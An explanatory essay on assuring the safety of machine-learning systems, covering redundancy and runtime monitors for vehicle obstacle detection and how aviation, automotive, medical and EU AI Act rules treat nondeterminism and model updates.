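Even if the hypothetical detector stays within its failure budget, a fleet with a million encounters a year could have 1,000 in which the detector does not trigger the brakes in time. The cars therefore need some protection against detector failures.

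### Why copies of one model share errors

Engineers often protect a system against a broken computer by running three copies and taking a majority vote. This helps if a hardware fault corrupts one copy, but not if the network itself fails to recognise a pedestrian, because all three copies have the same weights and receive the same image. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that replicated systems cannot correct a fault in an algorithm that every copy shares.

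When arithmetic doesn't repeat exactly, the outputs of healthy copies can differ in the last bits, so a voter that requires identical outputs could shut down a working computer. The voter can instead allow a tolerance, or take the median when the output is a number. Two healthy copies may still disagree when a score is very close to the threshold, so one split vote is weak evidence of a hardware fault.

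Three different models give more protection, but their errors are rarely independent. Suppose that each misses an obstacle with probability p, and that a share β of each model's misses is common to all three. The majority is wrong with a probability of about

βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1 in 1,000 and independent misses (β = 0), this is 3 in a million. If the models share only 10% of their misses, it rises to about 1 in 10,000, or 34 times as high. Models trained on the same photographs may well share more.

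In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million test cases each. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

The car could also brake whenever any one of three models detects an obstacle. This misses fewer obstacles, but it can cause up to three times as many false alarms.

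### A simple monitor that can take over

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, and the simple one takes over when a runtime monitor detects danger. Engineers can then tolerate unpredictable behaviour from the complex controller, as long as the monitor always switches in time.

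Bansal and colleagues apply this design to obstacle detection. They looked at four fatal automated-driving crashes with published investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected an obstacle in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored her presence. Their monitor therefore uses a conventional geometric algorithm to find objects in LiDAR data without classifying them, and brakes if the neural network has missed one that the car could hit.

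The algorithm's limits are easier to state than a neural network's. Bansal and colleagues illustrate them with a simple rule, under which the monitor always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the sensor. With invented values of a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the monitor detects anything at least half a metre tall within 40 metres.

This distance sets a speed limit. The car must be able to stop within the detection distance D, even after a switching delay t:

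vt + v² / (2A) ≤ D

where v is its speed and A its deceleration. In the example, the delay is 0.4 seconds: 0.1 to wait for the next LiDAR scan, 0.1 for a second scan to confirm the obstacle, 0.04 for processing and 0.16 for the brakes to respond. Only the processing time comes from a real measurement, which Bansal and colleagues cite for one processor core of a small embedded computer. The highest safe speed depends on the conditions:

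| Invented conditions | Detection distance | Deceleration | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, obstacle 0.5 m tall | 40 m | 8 m/s² | 0.4 s | 22.3 m/s (80 km/h) |
| The same, with slower switching | 40 m | 8 m/s² | 0.8 s | 19.7 m/s (71 km/h) |
| Wet road, obstacle 0.5 m tall | 40 m | 4 m/s² | 0.4 s | 16.4 m/s (59 km/h) |
| Dry road, obstacle 0.3 m tall | 20 m | 8 m/s² | 0.4 s | 15.0 m/s (54 km/h) |

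At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs 33 metres to stop, including the delay. If the camera's network misses a stationary obstacle 0.5 metres tall, detects it too late or alternates between detecting and missing it, the monitor still stops the car in time. The engineers don't need to know why the network failed. But the guarantee does not cover a person lying on the road, who may rise only 0.3 metres above it, unless the car slows to 15 metres per second.

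Human drivers are a much slower fallback. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) discusses cars that let the driver look away but expect them to take over on request. Critics doubt this works, because drivers may need more time to understand the situation than the car's sensors can give them. If a driver needed ten seconds, a car at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres.

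False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour. If one scan in 100,000 contains a false obstacle, the car brakes for no reason about every three hours, and the car behind may hit it. Requiring a second scan to confirm the obstacle would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but a cloud of steam can last for several scans. If one false obstacle in ten persists into the next scan, the car still brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Waiting for the second scan also adds 0.1 seconds to the delay, and the car travels two metres in that time at this speed.

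The fallback action must itself be safe. Stopping is safer for a car on a quiet street than on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

### Monitors also depend on uncertain perception

A monitor that uses sensors can miss an obstacle too. Fog, spray or a dark surface may weaken the LiDAR signal, and the rule for detection distance holds only when the sensor works as assumed. The guarantee given by Bansal and colleagues depends on this and also on messages between components always arriving on time. They tested their complete design in simulation, with injected detection faults.

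One reply is that the monitor has an easier task. Detecting that something is in the way requires less information than recognising a cyclist and predicting where they will go. The monitor also uses a different sensor and algorithm, so many causes of a missed camera detection, such as an unusual pattern on a lorry, won't affect it.

Using different sensors doesn't make failures independent. Suppose conditions fall outside the monitor's limits in 2% of encounters. Multiplying this by the camera network's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 2 missed obstacles per 100,000 encounters. But if those conditions are mainly fog and heavy rain, the network may miss 1 obstacle in 100 when they occur. If the monitor fails every time in those conditions, the two systems together miss 20 obstacles per 100,000 encounters. That is ten times the first estimate, though still a fifth of the network's miss rate alone.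 Engineers therefore need to test both systems together in bad weather instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

The car can also slow down when its sensor data is uncertain. If the LiDAR returns too few points from the road surface, the monitor can assume a shorter detection distance and reduce the speed limit. With a distance of 20 metres on a wet road, the formula gives 11.2 metres per second, or 40 kilometres per hour. This protects against conditions the monitor can recognise, but a fault that produces normal-looking data would leave the speed limit unchanged.

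Schneider and colleagues recommend relying mostly on a simple last layer of defence for safety, while making the outer layers good enough that the last layer should never have to act. They also describe the relationship between uncertain perception and estimates of risk as an open research problem. Simple physical measures, such as the time until a collision, leave out how other road users will react.

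The objection is harder to answer when no simple check exists. A company can use a second language model to block harmful answers, but that model may fail in the same cases as the first, and its verdicts may also vary, as the judge's did in Larsen's tests. The filter can reduce the rate of harmful answers, and engineers can estimate the remaining rate by testing, but they cannot derive a firm limit from the filter as they can from a stopping distance.

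## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Some safety rules for software are laws. Others are voluntary standards that regulators accept as evidence of compliance, and several of the newest are drafts that are not yet binding. The rules mainly require developers to limit how long a program takes, test it under realistic conditions and control every change. Few require identical outputs on every run.

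### Conventional aircraft software

Aviation authorities normally approve aircraft software using DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

Developers write requirements for the program, refine them into detailed ones, and link each to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must test the program with both normal and abnormal inputs. Their code review covers floating-point arithmetic, conflicts between tasks and worst-case execution time, so reviewers should notice if the order of additions can vary. That variation breaks the rules only if it can make the program violate a requirement. The configuration rules are stricter and require developers to be able to reproduce the exact executable program, both to manufacture it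 and to investigate it later.

A frozen neural network can meet the rules on timing and configuration. Traceability is much harder, because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. Code coverage is also uninformative, since a single image makes a network run nearly all of its multiplication loops. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 and similar standards to the shift from developing systems from requirements to developing them from data.

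### Europe's guidance for machine learning in aviation

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, set out what it expects in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper gives companies early, non-binding notice of what the agency may ask for, and it covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval.

EASA also limits how critical the application can be. It will not initially accept any component that contains machine-learning software at level A or B, and it will accept models trained without labelled data only at level D. Conventional designs can sometimes use two independent parts at a lower level than a single part would need. EASA does not allow this inside a machine-learning component, so a company cannot avoid the limit by running two networks in parallel there.

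The paper allows the deployed model to differ from the trained one within tolerances set by the developer, who converts the model for the aircraft's computer and checks that its outputs stay within them. Fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution are among the permitted changes, as long as they don't affect the model's behaviour. The failures that Jia and Rinard found in verified networks are a good reason to check Winograd convolution in particular.

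One objective requires developers to test the model's stability under input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the range of conditions in which it will operate. Another covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog.

EASA notes that GPUs can have "non-deterministic pipelining" and complicated interference between tasks, which existing hardware guidance does not cover. It says GPUs will need their own guidance.

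The work needed after a change depends on what changed. If a company moves an approved model to a new chip, it must again meet the objectives for implementing and testing the model, but it does not need to collect new data or meet the training objectives again. If it adopts a newer version of the training framework, it must also meet the training objectives again. A routine PyTorch upgrade could therefore create considerable work, but only if the company uses the new release to produce the approved model.

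### EASA's rulemaking proposal

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal is meant to support AI in the aviation domains that the EU AI Act identifies and to create a framework that could later extend to others. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, an article in the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task, with three months for public comment.

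The proposal was still pending in September 2026, when EASA (2026) presented it to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. In the conference paper, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and lists configuration control and in-service monitoring among the evidence authorities should expect.

In June 2026, EASA published a third issue of the concept paper, also as a proposal, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) said that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. EASA did not mention online learning in the announcement. Reinforcement learning does not require online learning, because a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before it flies.

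### ED-324/ARP6983

The aviation industry is writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that it was still listed as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

That date has moved repeatedly. An earlier version of the *WG-114* page from EUROCAE, the European group writing the standard, gave the end of 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

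The draft presented in 2025 covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and for aircraft only up to level C. For air-traffic systems, which use separate scales, it would allow software one level more critical than EASA's 2024 limit. A later version is due to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

The group describes AI systems in two ways that are hard to reconcile. EUROCAE's *WG-114* says they have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The second description fits a frozen model better, because such a model can give exactly the same answer each time it processes the same image.

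The presentation also classes graphics processors as "random hardware", a term engineers normally use for parts that fail at random. That approach covers a broken GPU, but it does not obviously cover a working one that adds numbers in a different order on each run.

### Road vehicles

Car makers use several standards together, because each deals with a different source of danger:

| Standard | Main subject | Variation it addresses directly |
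|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | faults in electronics and software | late, lost or misordered messages, and running time |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | systems that work as designed but are not good enough | weather, glare, sensor limits, unexpected situations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | gaps in training data and errors on unfamiliar inputs |

ISO 26262 requires developers to estimate the maximum time and memory their software will need. It also lists message faults to consider, including loss, delay and wrong order. The lost video frames in the demonstration brake assistant would fall under this standard even if every camera image were perfect.

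ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when all messages arrive on time but low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. Engineers using the standard look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. They also have to watch for new dangerous situations once the cars are on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to machine learning, with guidance on data, training, testing and monitoring in service. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. A document on AI from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, includes an entry on it.

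None of the three sets a numerical limit on rounding differences between runs. Engineers have to derive one from the vehicle's safety requirements, for example by finding the smallest change in a distance estimate that could make the vehicle brake too late.

Vehicle software updates fall under UN Regulation 156, which is legally binding in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates and must be able to identify the software in each vehicle. Before sending out an update, it must assess whether the update affects any approved system. If so, the approval authority may need to extend the approval.

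### Industrial systems

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, gives little guidance on neural networks. But it advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety levels, and against systems that reconfigure themselves while running. A developer who uses such a technique anyway has to justify it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is intended to fill the gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology to which developers can apply existing safety standards, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which no sufficient set of measures is yet known. The report discusses changes in the environment and systems that learn from their environment, so it addresses variation more directly than IEC 61508, but it contains only guidance. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply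 requirements.

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a related draft on the robustness of neural networks, defines stability as the ability to produce an "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Whether a system passes depends on what counts as the output. If camera shake moves a detector's score from 0.91 to 0.90 without changing its decision, the detector passes only if the output is taken to be the decision rather than the score.

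### Medical devices and planned changes

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Congress created an exception in December 2022. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

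1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the test results that an update must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

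Suppose that a program flags possible bleeding in brain scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan allows retraining on more scans from those brands. Each new version must be tested on 1,000 scans with confirmed bleeding, and the 95% lower limit on the share it finds must be at least 92%. If the program finds a share p of the n bleeds, that limit is about

p − 1.645 √(p(1 − p) / n)

The numbers are invented, but they show how the parts of a plan work together:

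| Proposed update | Test result | Can the company release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on more scans from the same brands | finds 945, lower limit 93.3% | yes, if it meets the plan's other conditions |
| Retrained in the same way on other scans | finds 930, lower limit 91.7% | no, it fails the test |
| Retrained to report strokes as well | finds 945, lower limit 93.3% | no, the plan does not include the new use |
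| Adjusts its own weights every night in each hospital | no single version to test | no, the plan does not describe this change |

The second update finds 93% of bleeds in the test, but the company cannot be confident that the update's true rate is at least 92%. The third passes the same test as the first but needs a new submission because it would change what the device is for.

The FDA does not rule out automatic updates, or updates that differ between hospitals, if the plan describes them and the protocol can verify them. A model that learned nightly in hundreds of hospitals would be difficult to authorise because the manufacturer would have to show that its protocol controls versions that do not exist yet. A plan with a few specific changes is easier to test.

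Because a good average can conceal negative flips, a careful manufacturer could add a limit on newly missed bleeds to its protocol.

Repeated updates are also hard to evaluate because the test data may change along with the model. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring three effects separately: how much the model improves on current data, how much the change of data shifts performance, and how well the model keeps what it knew. Suppose the old version scores 90% on last year's patients and 85% on this year's, while the new version scores 88% and 92%. The update gained seven points on current patients and lost two on the earlier group, but comparing 90% with 92% would show only a two-point gain.

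### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job applicants or creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

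"Consistently" refers to the level of performance, so the same input need not always produce the same output. But a system that ranks job applicants could stay 90% accurate from month to month even if 5% of applicants would get a different result on a second run. An applicant who lost an interview this way could reasonably call the system inconsistent, and the Act gives no figure for how much variation is acceptable.

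Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail. In its guideline on robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), identifies prEN 18229-2, which was still under development in December 2025, as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. Once the EU formally adopts the standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. For example, a lending model gets repayment data only for the applicants it approves. If it wrongly rejects everyone in one district, it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. The lender could break this loop by approving a small random sample of rejected applicants.

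Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale, when a system is substantially modified. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment, together with the measures that keep the system compliant. This resembles the FDA's approach. A provider cannot list weights that the system has not learned yet, so in practice it would have to specify what may change, within what limits, and how it will check the result.

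Most of these duties do not apply yet. The original dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

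The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety laws. When the EU adds rules on AI to those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Those requirements include Article 15, and EASA responded to them with NPA 2025-07. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act, so its exception for changes determined in advance does not automatically extend to aircraft.

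### Do regulators demand determinism?

People often claim that regulators accept only deterministic software. The claim combines several demands that engineers can meet separately:

| Rules | Same bits on every run | Limit on running time | Noisy or unusual inputs | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | no general rule | yes | tests of robustness | new evidence for whatever the change affects |
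| EASA's 2024 guidance | no, the developer sets tolerances | yes | tests of stability and robustness | repeat the affected objectives |
| Car standards and UN rules | no general rule | yes | mainly ISO 21448 | assess each update, extend approval if needed |
| FDA change plans | no general rule | only if the device needs one | tests in the plan | within the plan, or a new review if significant |
| EU AI Act | no general rule | no general rule | Article 15 | determined in advance, or reassessed if substantial |

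The best evidence for the claim that safety standards require bitwise repeatability comes from an old rule about the tools developers use to build and check aircraft software. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, allowed authorities to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In 2003, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told its staff in Order 8110.49 that people often interpreted this too strictly. A tool could count as deterministic if every output it might give for an input could be shown to be correct. The FAA kept the strict meaning only for tools that can affect the program installed in the aircraft.

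Even under the old rule, then, the strict requirement applied to how developers built the program. Training on a GPU often could not meet it, because the order of additions can vary between runs and produce different weights. A company can avoid this problem by archiving the trained weights and building the program from them, so nobody has to repeat the training exactly.

Aviation and car standards require evidence about timing because a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one. A brake controller can respond too late even if it produces identical bits on every run, and variation in the last bits doesn't necessarily make it miss a deadline.

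For traceability, investigators need to be able to link a decision to the relevant requirement, test and version. Logs and version numbers can provide much of this information even when a system's outputs vary. Exact repeatability makes an investigation easier, but investigators still need a record of which model was running.

The requirement that most affects machine learning is a **fixed configuration**. Aviation rules allow a new version only after the developer has provided evidence for it, which excludes a model that updates its weights in flight, even if its arithmetic is perfectly repeatable. A frozen model can meet this requirement despite small rounding differences between runs.

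The claim is therefore wrong as a general description of the rules, though it has some truth in practice. Developers whose system's outputs repeat exactly can compare two versions without statistics and reproduce a failure on the first attempt, while developers whose system's outputs vary have to justify a tolerance and run more tests.

### Should regulators admit only frozen models?

The case for freezing a model is that its test results still apply to the version in service, and that a failure in one vehicle reveals something about every other vehicle with the same version. SAE International and EUROCAE say they exclude online learning from the first issue of their standard to reduce risk.

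The main objection is that the world keeps changing, so a model's predictions can become much worse even if its software stays the same. When the pandemic altered shopping habits in March 2020, the accuracy of a model that the grocery service Instacart used to deal with out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61%.

A gradual change can also cause a frozen model to exceed its safety limit. Suppose that a car's detector misses 0.5 in 1,000 familiar vehicles but 50 in 1,000 scooters of a new type, and that its limit is 1 miss in 1,000 encounters. If scooters make up a share s of encounters, the total miss rate is

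0.0005(1 − s) + 0.05s

This exceeds the limit once s passes about 1%. If the share starts at zero and grows by half a percentage point a year, the detector becomes unacceptable after about two years, even though its weights have not changed.

Each frozen version can still be replaced. In this example, a manufacturer that releases a tested update every year could add scooters to the training data in time. But if scooters reached 2% of encounters within a month, the fleet would exceed its limit until the next update, unless the manufacturer restricted where the cars could drive or a runtime monitor caught the missed scooters. A slow approval process therefore adds risk, because it keeps a known fault in service.

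Online learning might not cope better with a sudden change. In simulations of shifting patient populations, Burgon and colleagues found stable learning and retention when the shift was gradual, but a trade-off between adapting and retaining old knowledge when it was rapid. Fast adaptation would help most with sudden changes, but its response to them is also the hardest to test in advance.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during use. This lets regulators start with the easier case without permanently banning the other. For a system that can kill people within seconds, frozen versions with prompt, tested updates are currently better justified, because developers know how to collect evidence for them.

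Limited adaptation may be acceptable sooner than unrestricted learning. Suppose a detector can adjust only one number, a brightness correction between −0.2 and 0.2. Engineers can test it at 41 settings spaced 0.01 apart, show that performance changes little between neighbouring settings, and approve the whole range. With ten adjustable numbers, the same grid would have 41¹⁰ combinations, about 13 million billion, which is too many to test. The engineers would instead need a mathematical proof or a much tighter limit on what the system may change.
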